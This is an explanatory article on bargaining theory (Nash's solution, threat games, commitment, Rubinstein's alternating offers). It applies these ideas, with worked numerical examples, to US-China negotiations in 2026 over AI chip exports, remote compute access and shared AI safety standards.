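# Threat points in bargaining over shared AI standards and compute arrangements

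## What the parties bargain over and what happens if they fail to agree

In bargaining theory, a threat point is the set of payoffs the parties would receive if talks failed and each did what it had chosen to do in that event. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Three days later President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted.

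It is unclear whether the chip rule had anything to do with the guardrails. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in the Chinese account of the meeting. But a government that controls chips can change how another government would fare without an agreement, and that may change what the two agree on.

### The terms on the table

Much of the bargaining concerns compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. An exporting government can grant or refuse chip licences. It can also restrict remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as generally meaning the use of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. The parties also bargain over common safety tests, reports of AI incidents, and pacing agreements, which would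 limit how fast AI capabilities advance.

A single deal can cover both standards and compute. In a December 2024 article, the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described a proposal by the analysts Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe to trade compute for safety rules. A country that wanted American chips might have to report AI incidents, set up a national safety institute, protect models against theft and check who rents its data centres.

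| Term of a deal | Who bargains over it | What money can settle | What money settles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests | States, blocs, developers | The cost of testing | Control over who writes the standard |
| Incident reporting | States, developers | Staff and systems | Exposure of secrets |
| Pacing limits | Leading states and developers | Some lost revenue | A lost lead in capability |
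| Chip licences | Exporting and importing states, chip makers | Prices and fees | Military use of the chips |
| Remote access | Exporting states, host countries, cloud companies and their customers | Rent | Who gains capability from the rented chips |
| Shared data centres | Host countries, investors, developers | Capital, land and power | Physical control of the site |

Developers and states often sit in the same negotiation. In Carnegie's account of a partnership between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, Microsoft waited for export licences while the American and Emirati governments settled terms, and G42 reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese firms and removed equipment made by Huawei. Parties that act together, including by making joint threats, form a coalition. A single government can also contain several parties. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control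 bureau, described the text of the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, a law firm, took that wording as a sign of a split between agencies. Bargaining theory usually treats each party as having one consistent set of preferences, so it leaves out such splits.

Payoffs are transferable when one party can give up an amount and another gains the same amount, as with money that both value equally. Rents and licence fees come close. Security, a lead in capability and control of a standard are non-transferable because nobody can hand them over at a fixed rate. Real summits mix the two kinds. The September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi produced an AI safety channel, a renewed pledge to work on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods, and a Chinese promise to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal, according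 to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Coal has a market price, unlike a channel for warning the other side about a dangerous AI system.

### From outcomes to payoffs

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, shows how a theorist models a negotiation, using a hypothetical case in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the candidate will charge on EU goods while it joins. The theorist lists every possible agreement, works out what happens if there is none (the old tariff stays and the candidate does not join), and puts a number on how much each side values each outcome. The theorist then plots each agreement as a point on a graph, with one side's payoff on each axis.

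The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that an agreement could deliver. Its frontier is the part where no party can gain unless another loses. The disagreement point is the combination of payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. No rational party therefore accepts less than its disagreement payoff.

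The threat point takes some work to identify in practice. When the presidents met in Shenzhen, a trade truce was due to run until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China had also suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the suspension would expire in late November. Failure to agree on AI could have left both arrangements in place or helped to unravel them. A party's outside option is what it gets by leaving the talks for good, which is distinct from what it gets while they drag on. For China, that might mean relying permanently on its own chips.

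Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, gives three ways to fix the disagreement point:

- Take the payoff that each party can guarantee itself even if the other does its worst. For two countries that trade chips and minerals, that means something like a full embargo in both directions.
- Take an equilibrium without cooperation, in which each party does what suits it best given what the other does. That could well be ordinary trade under licence.
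- Derive the point from the threats that rational parties would choose. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended bargaining theory to such cases with what is now known as the threat game: the parties first commit to threats, and the bargaining solution then fixes the agreement.

### Nash's solution

A feasible set usually contains many deals that both parties prefer to no deal. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick one. Write u1 and u2 for the two parties' payoffs from a deal, and d1 and d2 for their payoffs without one. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement, no worse than disagreement for either party, that maximises

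(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2)

In an example with invented numbers, A and B can divide 10 units, which both value equally, in any way they like. Without a deal, each gets 3. If A takes x, then B takes 10 − x, and the product of their gains is (x − 3)(7 − x). This product is 2 × 2 = 4 at x = 5, but 3 × 1 = 3 at x = 6. The even split gives the largest product, so each gets 5.

If B's fallback drops to 1 and nothing else changes, the product becomes (x − 3)(9 − x), which is largest at x = 6, so A gets 6 and B gets 4. In general, each party gets its own fallback plus half of what remains of the 10 units after subtracting both fallbacks.

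B's fallback fell by 2 and its share of the deal fell by 1. A gains the unit that B loses, because the total has not grown. The parties agree, so B never receives the fallback payoff of 1 that caused this shift. B now has more to gain from signing, since the deal beats its fallback by 3 units instead of 2.

The product may look arbitrary, but Nash derived it from a few requirements. Kıbrıs lists four axioms:

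- Pareto optimality: the parties do not settle for a deal if another would make one of them better off at no cost to the other.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get identical payoffs.
- Scale invariance: the units in which an analyst records a party's payoffs make no difference to the deal. Doubling every number on B's scale doubles B's figure in the solution and leaves the real agreement as it was.
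- Contraction independence, also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become impossible, but the one the parties would have chosen remains open, they still choose it.

The Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies all four. (Nash numbered three conditions, because his measure of utility had no fixed unit to begin with. Narahari counts five, adding that neither party gets less than its fallback.)

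Contraction independence has drawn the most argument. Suppose A can never get more than 6 of the 10 units, and both fallbacks are 3. Nash's solution still gives each party 5, since an even split remains possible. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule in 1975 that takes account of the most each party could hope for, and it gives A about 4.7 and B about 5.3. Both rules measure gains from the disagreement point, though, and with no cap on A's share, both give A 6 and B 4 if B's fallback drops to 1.

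Dropping symmetry matters more for interpreting a real deal. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version in which one party has more bargaining power and takes a larger share of the gains. If A has three quarters of the weight and both fallbacks stay at 3, the result is again 6 for A and 4 for B. Someone who saw only the final split could not tell whether A had more bargaining power or B had a worse fallback. Attitudes to risk can also change a deal. In the tariff example, the candidate wants a high tariff and the EU a low one. If both are risk-neutral, they settle halfway. When Kıbrıs makes the candidate more risk-averse, the tariff falls to a third of the maximum, even though neither side's fallback has changed.

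### What money changes

Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine small goods between them and value each good differently. Under Nash's solution without money, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. Any more even trade of these goods would give a lower result when the two gains are multiplied together.

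When Bill and Jack can use money, they first pick the exchange with the largest total gain, then use cash to equalise their profits. If one unit of utility is worth one unit of money, Nash's table implies that Bill should keep the ball, because he values it more than Jack does. That raises the total gain from 17 to 18, and a payment of 5 from Bill to Jack leaves each with a gain of 9.

AI agreements resemble the barter case more than the cash case. A government might accept lower chip revenue in return for investment, but perhaps no sum would make up for losing a military lead. The 10-unit example simplifies bargaining by assuming freely divisible units, so its exact shares should not be applied to a dispute about security.

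### Threats, warnings and offers

Nash's 1950 paper covers the simpler case in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, so neither can threaten the other. When one party can act against the other, it helps to distinguish three kinds of statement.

In a threat, A says that if B refuses, A will make B worse off than B would otherwise be. China's commerce ministry made a threat on 17 November, saying that "China will take countermeasures" if the United States persisted with its chip restrictions, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A warning describes a consequence that the speaker would not bring about in order to win the argument. If A tells B that without common tests an accident in B's own laboratories will leave B 2 units worse off, B may revise its fallback from 3 to 1 just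 as it would under a threat, but A has not chosen that outcome. An offer promises B something better than it would otherwise have, which makes agreeing more valuable.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. A contract that provides chips in return for incident reporting looks like an offer to a country that never had access to the chips. A Gulf state that could buy them freely until the United States extended its export controls beyond China may see the same contract as a threat. The payoffs are the same either way, but how a country sees the contract may well change how it responds.

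Suppose instead that A has already imposed a restriction that lowers B's payoff by 2 units and will stay in place whether or not they reach a deal. B's fallback drops to 1, but the total they can share also drops from 10 to 8. A still gets 5, and B gets 3, so the restriction hurts B without improving A's bargain. It works as a threat only if A would lift it in return for agreement, which is why it matters that the November chip rule is not linked to the guardrail talks.

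Even a conditional threat may fail to move B if B does not find it credible. In the 10-unit example, B simply believed that its fallback was 1. A threat is credible if the party would carry it out once talks had failed, either because it would then prefer to or because something binds it. A commitment is an arrangement that binds a party to act in a stated way even if it would later prefer not to.

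Nash's account of when changing the fallback changes the deal assumes two highly rational parties, equally skilled at bargaining, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. AI bargaining often involves more than two parties, and they may not even agree on how bad a fallback is. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same day Trump told reporters that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". The two remarks suggest quite different estimates of how well China would do without American chips. According to Carnegie, if the US government underestimates its leverage, it gives away a strategic technology for minor concessions, and if it overestimates that leverage,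 it loses the deal and leaves the market to China.

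## Theory for two parties: how a threat changes the division

In his 1953 threat game, Nash assumed that the parties can discuss the situation and agree on an enforceable joint plan. They make their threats before they negotiate.

### The steps of the threat game

1. Each party picks a threat without knowing what the other is picking. From then on it has no choice about carrying the threat out if the talks fail.
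2. Each party learns the other's threat. Together the two threats fix the disagreement point.
3. Each party, again acting alone, names the payoff it demands.
4. If some feasible agreement gives both parties what they demand, they get it. Otherwise both carry out their threats.

A threat in this game can be any action a country chooses to take if the two sides fail to agree, whether hostile or as ordinary as continuing to trade.

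The third step has a problem, which is that many pairs of demands are stable. Suppose A and B can divide 10 units and each has a fallback of 3. A's best demand is 6 if it is sure that B will demand 4, and 4 if it is sure that B will demand 6. Nash solved this by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. A higher demand then carries a higher risk that the two demands clash, in which case each party loses whatever it stood to gain over its fallback. The party with more to gain is therefore more cautious, and the demands are stable only when both gains are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the demands approach the Nash bargaining solution.

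This also explains why a bad fallback leaves a party with less even when the talks succeed. If B's fallback drops to 1, B has more to lose from a clash and asks for less.

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, leave out the demands and give the parties the Nash bargaining solution as soon as they have chosen their threats. Each party chooses its threat for its effect on the final deal.

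### Transferable payoffs

Let s be the total that an agreement delivers, and let d1 and d2 be the fallbacks of A and B. Each party gets its own fallback plus half of what remains of the total, so A gets

d1 + (s − d1 − d2)/2 = (s + d1 − d2)/2

and B gets (s + d2 − d1)/2. The fallbacks matter only through the difference between them. An embargo that would cost each side 3 units leaves the deal where it was, however much damage it would do. A gains from a threat if carrying it out would cost B more than it would cost A, and A's share then rises by half of the excess.

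In an invented example, A sells advanced chips, B sells refined minerals, and an agreement on AI standards and trade is worth 10 units. If the talks fail, each can carry on trading or restrict its exports. If A restricts, A loses 1 unit and B loses 3; if B restricts, B loses 1 unit and A loses 2. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B carries on | B restricts |
|---|---|---|
| A carries on | Fallback (3, 3), deal (5, 5) | Fallback (1, 2), deal (4.5, 5.5) |
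| A restricts | Fallback (2, 0), deal (6, 4) | Fallback (0, −1), deal (5.5, 4.5) |

By committing to restrict, A gets 1 unit more from the deal and B gets half a unit more, whatever the other does. Both therefore commit, and the division moves from (5, 5) to (5.5, 4.5). B ends up with less than A, but its threat is still worth making because B would get only 4 if A alone committed.

Neither party restricts anything, because they reach a deal. If the talks failed and both were free to choose again, each would rather carry on, whatever the other did. A would get 3 instead of 2 if B carried on, and 1 instead of 0 if B restricted. B would get 3 instead of 2 if A carried on, and 0 instead of −1 if A restricted. The rise in A's share from 5 to 5.5 therefore depends entirely on commitment to the threats. If neither party can bind itself, the fallback is (3, 3) and the deal is an even split.

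Another method sets the fallback at what each party can guarantee itself. By carrying on, A is sure of at least 1 and B of at least 0, so the fallback is (1, 0) and the deal is again (5.5, 4.5). This matches the threat game only because of the numbers in this example. If restricting lowered A's payoff by 2 units instead of 1, both parties would still commit to restrict, but the fallback in the threat game would be (−1, −1) and the deal (5, 5). The guarantees would not change, because they leave out how much a threat harms the party that makes it.

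Nash's model also leaves out the possibility that talks fail by accident. Suppose the talks in the example collapse with some fixed probability, whatever the parties do. The exchange of threats gives A half a unit more when the talks succeed and leaves A 3 units worse off when they fail, so A is better off overall only if the chance of failure is below one in seven. Yet each party, taking the other's choice as given, does better by committing to a threat as long as the chance is below one in three. When the chance of failure is between one in seven and one in three, both parties make threats, and both would be better off if neither could.

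### Why the result is unique

In the example, every deal adds up to 10, so anything one party gains by changing its threat comes out of the other's share. Abreu and Pearce point out that the same holds without transferable payoffs, because the Nash bargaining solution always lies on the frontier. The choice of threats is therefore strictly competitive, even though the negotiation as a whole can benefit both parties.

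A strictly competitive game cannot have two equilibria with different payoffs. Suppose A gets 6 in one equilibrium and 5 in another. In the first, B's threat already gives A the lowest payoff possible against A's threat, so A's threat guarantees A at least 6 whatever B does. A could use that same threat in the second and get at least 6 instead of 5, so the second is not an equilibrium. Several pairs of equilibrium threats may lead to the same deal, and each party can then use its threat from any of them.

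A threat sometimes works only if the other party cannot predict it. Suppose A can cut off either of two inputs and B has time to arrange a substitute for only one. If A names the input in advance, B covers it and the threat has no effect. A does better by committing to choose the input by coin toss. If cutting the uncovered input opens a gap of 4 units between the fallbacks in A's favour, and cutting the covered one opens no gap, the expected gap is 2. With 10 units to divide, A gets 6. Nash allowed for such randomised threats, and the disagreement point is then the expected payoff from them.

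Nash's model of demands was one of two routes to his solution. The other, which Nash had already set out in a 1950 version of the paper, starts from axioms. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, restates the two axioms that deal with threats:

- Taking some threats away from a party never makes it better off.
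- For each party, there is some way of limiting both sides to a single threat that does not make that party better off.

Losing options never helps a party in Nash's game, because the party can already bind itself to a course of action. A negotiator who can't do this often gains when someone else restricts its options.

In the chips and minerals example, these two axioms are enough to determine the deal. If A can only restrict, the first axiom implies that A does no better than in the full game. The second implies that A does at least as well in this narrower game as in some single pairing of threats, and restricting gives A at least 5.5 in every pairing. So A must get at least 5.5 in the full game. The same reasoning with B limited to restricting shows that B must get at least 4.5. Since the total is 10, A gets exactly 5.5 and B gets exactly 4.5.

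### Threats during long negotiations

In the example, B still gets 4.5, which is more than the 3 it would have had from ordinary trade. But a threat can leave a party worse off than if there had been no deal and no threats. In a game that Treutlein constructs, each of two parties gets 3 if they act separately and neither makes threats. Nash's solution would then give them 4 each. The second party also has an action that would reduce its own payoff by 1 and the first party's by 6. If it commits to taking that action unless they reach a deal, the fallback becomes (−3, 2), and the deal gives the first party 2.5 and the second 4.75. The first party accepts 2.5 because refusing would now leave it with −3 instead of 3.

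Treutlein raises two objections to using the threat point. People often cannot commit to acting against their own interests, and rational agents should perhaps refuse to give in to coercion.

Repeated dealings make part of the commitment problem easier. In Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model, two parties affect each other's payoffs in every period until they sign an enforceable contract. Their example is two countries whose policies affect each other before they sign a treaty on trade or pollution. Without a further assumption, almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce therefore add a small chance that each party is a stubborn type that follows a fixed rule for its demands and actions. A rational party can pretend to be such a type, and the two sides then wait to see who gives in.

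When the chance of meeting a genuinely stubborn type is close to zero, each party can secure almost exactly its payoff from Nash's threat game. To do so, it demands that payoff, accepts nothing less, and carries out its Nash threat until the other side gives in. In the chips and minerals example, A would stop exporting chips at once and resume when it got its 5.5.

Abreu and Pearce (2015) support the solution differently in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*. They formalise a suggestion Nash made but did not pursue about how to choose among the equilibria of his game, and apply the same reasoning to a game without a fixed end. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game.

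Both models still assume that the parties can sign binding contracts. That assumption fits a cloud company renting out chips better than it fits two governments, which have no court to hold them to a pacing agreement. The 2007 model also assumes that both sides are equally patient, which may not be true of a government facing an election and one that is not.

### When payoffs cannot be passed on

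When payoffs are not transferable, the rate at which one party's loss becomes the other's gain may vary along the frontier. Suppose the frontier consists of two straight lines, one from (0, 8) to (6, 6) and the other from (6, 6) to (8, 0). Above the corner at (6, 6), A gives up 3 units for each unit B gains, and below it, B gives up 3 units for each unit A gains.

Nash's solution maximises the product of the two gains, so the deal should move along the frontier if a small step would raise one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. With a fallback of (3, 3), both parties gain 3 at the corner, (6, 6). Raising A's gain by 1 per cent, or 0.03, would lower B's by 0.09, or 3 per cent. A step in B's favour would lower A's gain just as much, so the deal stays at the corner.

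If B's fallback falls to 1, B gains 5 at the corner, and the same loss of 0.09 is 1.8 per cent of that gain. This is still more than the 1 per cent rise in A's gain, so the deal stays at (6, 6). With A's fallback at 3, B's would have to fall below −3 before the deal moved. If the fallback is (4.5, 0), however, A gains only 1.5 at the corner and B gains 6. Raising A's gain by 1 per cent now reduces B's gain by only 0.75 per cent, so the deal moves down the steep part of the frontier to (6.25, 5.25).

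The corner can remove the reason for making threats. The four possible fallbacks in the chips and minerals example were (3, 3), (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −1), and on this frontier all four lead to (6, 6). So neither party gains by committing to restrict, and if the talks might fail, each does better by planning to carry on.

Such corners are not rare. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (Vazirani, 2009) shows that when straight lines bound the feasible set, the solution lies either on one of the lines or at a corner where two meet. A wide range of fallbacks can lead to the same corner.

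Along a straight part of the frontier, the slope determines which threats are worth making. On the steep part below (6, 6), A gets (24 + 3d1 − d2)/6, so a threat that would lower A's disagreement payoff by 1 unit helps A only if it would lower B's by more than 3. B gains from a threat that would lower A's disagreement payoff by 1 unit as long as it would lower B's own by less than 3.

With transferable payoffs, the side that an embargo would hurt less would gain from threatening it. A loss of military security in one country and a loss of chip supplies in another have no common unit, but Nash's theory can still compare them, using the rate at which the parties could trade gains at the point where they would otherwise settle. To predict the effect of a chip threat, an analyst would need to know how much damage carrying it out would do to each side and what each government would give up for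 slightly better terms.

### A choice between standards

The corner frontier fits a choice among a few indivisible standards. Let (8, 0) stand for a deal on A's own safety tests, (0, 8) for a deal on B's, and (6, 6) for a common set. The straight lines between these points represent lotteries. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who cannot agree on the park or the cinema and toss a coin, so that each gets the average of the two payoffs. The deal at (6.25, 5.25) would mean adopting the common tests with probability 7/8 and A's tests with probability 1/8.

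Governments are unlikely to draw lots over a safety standard, but they might get a similar result by using A's tests for a few kinds of AI system and the common tests for the rest. If that is impossible too, only the three points remain. Nash's axioms assume a feasible set without such gaps, but one can still compare the Nash products. With a fallback of (4.5, 0), the product is 9 for the common tests and 0 for A's, so the common tests remain the choice. A threat that lowers B's fallback changes nothing until the fallback drops below −4.5, when the choice jumps to A's tests.

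This protection disappears if the parties can pay each other. The common tests produce the largest total payoff, 12 units, compared with 8 for either party's own tests. With one-for-one payments, the frontier becomes the straight line on which payoffs add up to 12. With a fallback of (3, 3), the deal is still (6, 6). If B's fallback drops to 1, the deal moves to (7, 5). The parties keep the common tests and B pays A 1 unit, perhaps through tariff cuts or purchases.

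Adding trade to talks about AI standards can make a deal easier to reach, but it can also let threats influence its terms. A government that feels vulnerable to them might prefer to negotiate the standard separately, which would give its opponent a reason to insist on negotiating both together.

Real standards are probably less rigid than the example. Governments can adjust how often developers run a test, which models it covers and who sees the results. Each adjustable detail adds points to the frontier and rounds off the corner, so smaller threats can change the division.

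### Other ways to divide the gains

The results so far depend on Nash's solution with equal bargaining power. Other rules respond differently to the same fallback.

In the weighted version with transferable payoffs, A gets its fallback plus a fixed share w of the joint gain. If B's fallback drops by 1 unit, A gains w. If A's own fallback rises by 1 unit, A gains 1 − w. A strong bargainer (w above 1/2) therefore gains more from lowering the other side's fallback than from raising its own by the same amount, while a weak bargainer gains less. As Vazirani notes, Kalai showed that weights of three to one give the same result as an unweighted game with three copies of A and one of B.

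Bargaining weights can also change who makes threats. Suppose A has three quarters of the bargaining power in the chips and minerals example. A still gains by committing to restrict, but B no longer does. B's threat would cost B 1 unit and A 2 units, and a quarter of the bargaining power is too little to turn that into a better deal. Only A threatens, and the deal is (8, 2), which leaves B with less than it would have had if both had carried on trading.

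The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from each party's aspiration, which Kıbrıs defines as the most it could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. Each party then receives the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Lowering B's fallback moves the point from which B's gain is measured. It also raises A's aspiration, because B would now accept a worse deal.

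The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain over their fallbacks, measured in units. The table compares the rules when B's fallback drops from 3 to 1.

| Rule | Payoffs add up to 12, fallback (3, 3) | Payoffs add up to 12, fallback (3, 1) | Corner at (6, 6), fallback (3, 3) | Corner at (6, 6), fallback (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal power | (6, 6) | (7, 5) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
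| Nash, A has three quarters of the power | (7.5, 4.5) | (9, 3) | (6, 6) | (6.5, 4.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6, 6) | (7, 5) | (6, 6) | (6.27, 5.2) |
| Egalitarian | (6, 6) | (7, 5) | (6, 6) | (6.5, 4.5) |

When payoffs are transferable, the three rules that treat the parties alike give identical answers, so the choice between them doesn't affect the value of a threat. At the corner their answers differ, and only Nash's solution with equal power leaves the common standard unchanged. (The weighted and egalitarian results match in the last column because the weights of three to one happen to equal the slope of the frontier there.) A prediction that threats will not shift an indivisible standard is weaker than a prediction about money, because it depends on Nash's particular rule and on the parties being fairly evenly matched.

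The egalitarian rule also needs a common unit for the two parties' payoffs. In the (7, 5) deal, doubling every number on B's scale would raise A's payoff from 7 to 8.33. The same change would not affect A's payoff under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which are scale invariant. Security and a lead in AI have no common unit, so the parties would have to agree on how to compare their losses before they could use the egalitarian rule.

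### Does a better fallback always help?

Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that the best-known solutions give a party more when its fallback improves and everything else stays the same. The solutions do not always meet the stricter requirement that no other party gains as well. They always meet it for two parties on a downward-sloping frontier, but may not with three or more.

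Bossert states the first requirement more cautiously, asking only that a party not lose when its fallback improves. The party may not gain, as the corner shows. If B's fallback rises from 1 to 3, Nash's solution still gives B 6. Likewise, A gained nothing from the threat to lower B's fallback from 3 to 1.

*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses a stronger condition, that each party's payoff must strictly fall whenever another party's fallback rises. Nash's solution fails this condition because of the corner. The paper adds other conditions, including that the agreed deal should not change if the disagreement point moves straight towards it. Only the weighted egalitarian solutions, which divide the gains in fixed proportions, satisfy all of them.

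The condition on partial progress matters for interim agreements. Suppose two governments sign a deal that takes them halfway from their fallback to the final deal they would have reached, and it stays in force if later talks fail. Under Nash's solution or the egalitarian one, they still reach the same final deal. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution they may not, because the interim deal changes the highest payoff each can hope for. In the corner example with a fallback of (3, 1), the interim deal would lower A's final payoff from 6.27 to 6.21.

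For two parties, Thomson's result implies that a threat which lowers B's fallback at no cost to A never leaves A with a worse deal. But he held the feasible set fixed, and a threat that damages relations can also reduce what an agreement delivers. If B's fallback falls from 3 to 1 in the 10-unit example, A's share rises from 5 to 6. If the same threat also makes B so wary of relying on A that an agreement is now worth only 7 units, A gets 4.5, less than the 5 it would have had without the threat.

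## Theory of credibility: which threats count, and how to resist them

In the chips and minerals example, A gets a better deal by committing to stop its chip exports if the talks fail, even though it would then rather keep trading. Nash assumes that the commitment holds. Without a binding commitment, B might refuse to concede and wait for A to change its mind.

### How a party can bind itself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked where such commitments come from. A firm that promises to match a competitor's price cut is only saying what it would want to do anyway. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents, by contrast, would have no reason to strike before or after the employer refuses. But it does have a reason to commit itself to striking, because if the threat works, it won't have to strike.

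In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Such a contract mostly moves the negotiation to the third party, so it works best if that person is hard to reach or is known for never renegotiating.

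Governments have other ways to bind themselves. Schelling points out that a president who negotiates within limits set by law can refuse a concession convincingly if Congress clearly won't meet in time to change the law. So a chip ban in a statute would commit the United States more firmly than a rule that the Commerce Department can withdraw. A leader can also stir up public opinion against any compromise, but this works only if the public learns both what the leader demanded and what the leader accepted. A government that negotiates over chips with many countries can argue that a concession to one would weaken its position with all the others, but a country with a single supplier can't make that argument.

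Commitment can also prevent a deal. Schelling imagines a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final. The first party to name a price then wins. But if the two bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and there is no sale.

A party that can commit to a demand as well as a threat does better than in Nash's game. If A binds itself to stop exports unless it gets at least 9 of the 10 units, B must choose between 1 and 0. A gets only 6 under Nash's solution, where it commits only to what it will do if the talks fail. In Nash's game with transferable payoffs, a threat must also hurt B more than A to work. Schelling's threats can work even when they would hurt A more, as when the driver of a new car threatens to hit an old one.

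Linking two issues can also create a threat. Suppose two sets of safety tests cost 3 units each, only one country can run each set, and each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. (The numbers are Schelling's, though he wrote about unnamed projects.) If the countries discuss the tests separately, B runs both, because A would lose by running either. If B threatens to drop both unless A runs one, A agrees, because it can pay 3 to get 4. B's costs then fall from 6 to 3. But the threat works only if A believes B would give up the 2 it could gain by running both sets alone.

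### Bargaining without commitment

At the other extreme, neither party in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model can bind itself to anything. Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) calls the model the great success of the attempt to explain Nash's solution through the moves of individual bargainers.

A and B take turns to propose a division of 10 units. If one rejects the other's offer, a round passes and the party that rejected makes the next offer. Delay is costly, because a unit received one round later is worth only δ units now, where δ is a little below 1. The division follows in three steps:

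1. Let x be what a party gets when it is its turn to propose. The two are equally patient, so x is the same for both.
2. A party that rejects an offer will get x in the next round, which is worth δx now. It therefore accepts any offer of at least δx.
3. The proposer offers exactly δx and keeps the rest, so x = 10 − δx, which gives x = 10/(1 + δ).

If δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets 5.26 and the other party 4.74. As the rounds become shorter, δ approaches 1 and the division approaches an even split. The parties agree at once. If the second party announced that it would hold out for 7, the first could ignore it, because the second party would do better to accept 4.74 than to wait.

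When the rounds are short, the more patient side gets the larger share. If B discounts the future at twice A's rate, for example, A gets two thirds of the total. In AI talks, the impatient side might be a country that expects its position to weaken with each new generation of models.

### Waiting and walking away

The parties in this model receive nothing until they agree. Now suppose that an agreement is worth 10 units a year, and that while the talks continue, A receives a units a year and B receives b. With short rounds, the same reasoning gives A

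(10 + a − b)/2

This is Nash's solution with (a, b) as the disagreement point, so a lower payoff for B during the talks shifts the deal towards A.

An outside option has a different effect. Suppose each party gets 3 a year during the talks, which would lead to an even split, but B can reject an offer, leave for good and get 4 a year. B gets 5 by staying, so it would not leave, and A has no reason to offer more. An analyst who treated the 4 as B's disagreement payoff would wrongly predict that B gets 5.5. If leaving would give B 6, A has to offer 6. Under this outside option principle, an outside option changes the deal only if it beats what the party would get anyway. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky drew the distinction in 1986, and experimenters have since tested it in the laboratory.

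The principle assumes that a party leaves only by choice. But talks can also collapse by accident, and Rasmusen notes that the loss from delay in Rubinstein's model can represent that risk. The payoffs after a collapse then matter even though nobody would choose them. With both impatience and a risk of collapse, the disagreement point lies between the payoffs during the talks and those after a collapse. It is halfway between them if the yearly risk of collapse equals the yearly discount rate.

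The table applies this test to three restrictions on chips. Ordinary trade gives each side 3 units a year, and a full halt in chip exports leaves A with 2 and B with 0. The table assumes that A would carry out each measure.

| Measure | While talks continue | If talks end for good | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (5, 5) |
| Permanent ban if talks end, no risk of accidental collapse | (3, 3) | (2, 0) | (5, 5) |
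| Permanent ban if talks end, risk of collapse equal to the discount rate | (3, 3) | (2, 0) | (5.5, 4.5) |
| Licence suspended until there is a deal | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (6, 4) |
| Slow licence that halves the effect of a suspension | (2.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 1.5) | (5.5, 4.5) |

The permanent ban affects the deal only if the talks might collapse or B had a good reason to leave, even though it sounds like the most severe threat. For example, if B could get 6 by leaving and the ban would cut that to 2, B's share of the deal would fall from 6 to 5. A suspended licence puts pressure on B every month, and a slow one does too, but less.

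A measure's label is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. A "permanent" ban already in force works like a suspended licence if A would lift it in return for a deal. A licence delayed by a backlog gives A no leverage if the backlog would remain after a deal.

Two large states may not be able to stop dealing with each other. In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics contrast a buyer in a bazaar, who can walk to the next shop, with countries, which cannot change their neighbours. They argue that when parties cannot leave, their relative strength in a conflict should determine the whole division. In their example, two siblings dispute an inheritance of 10 euros. A court fight would waste 7 euros and leave the stronger sibling with 2 and the weaker with 1. The siblings agree to secure those amounts and argue only about the other 7, where the same reasoning applies. In the end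 the stronger sibling gets 6.67 euros. Nash's solution would give that sibling 5.5, because it divides the 7 euros equally.

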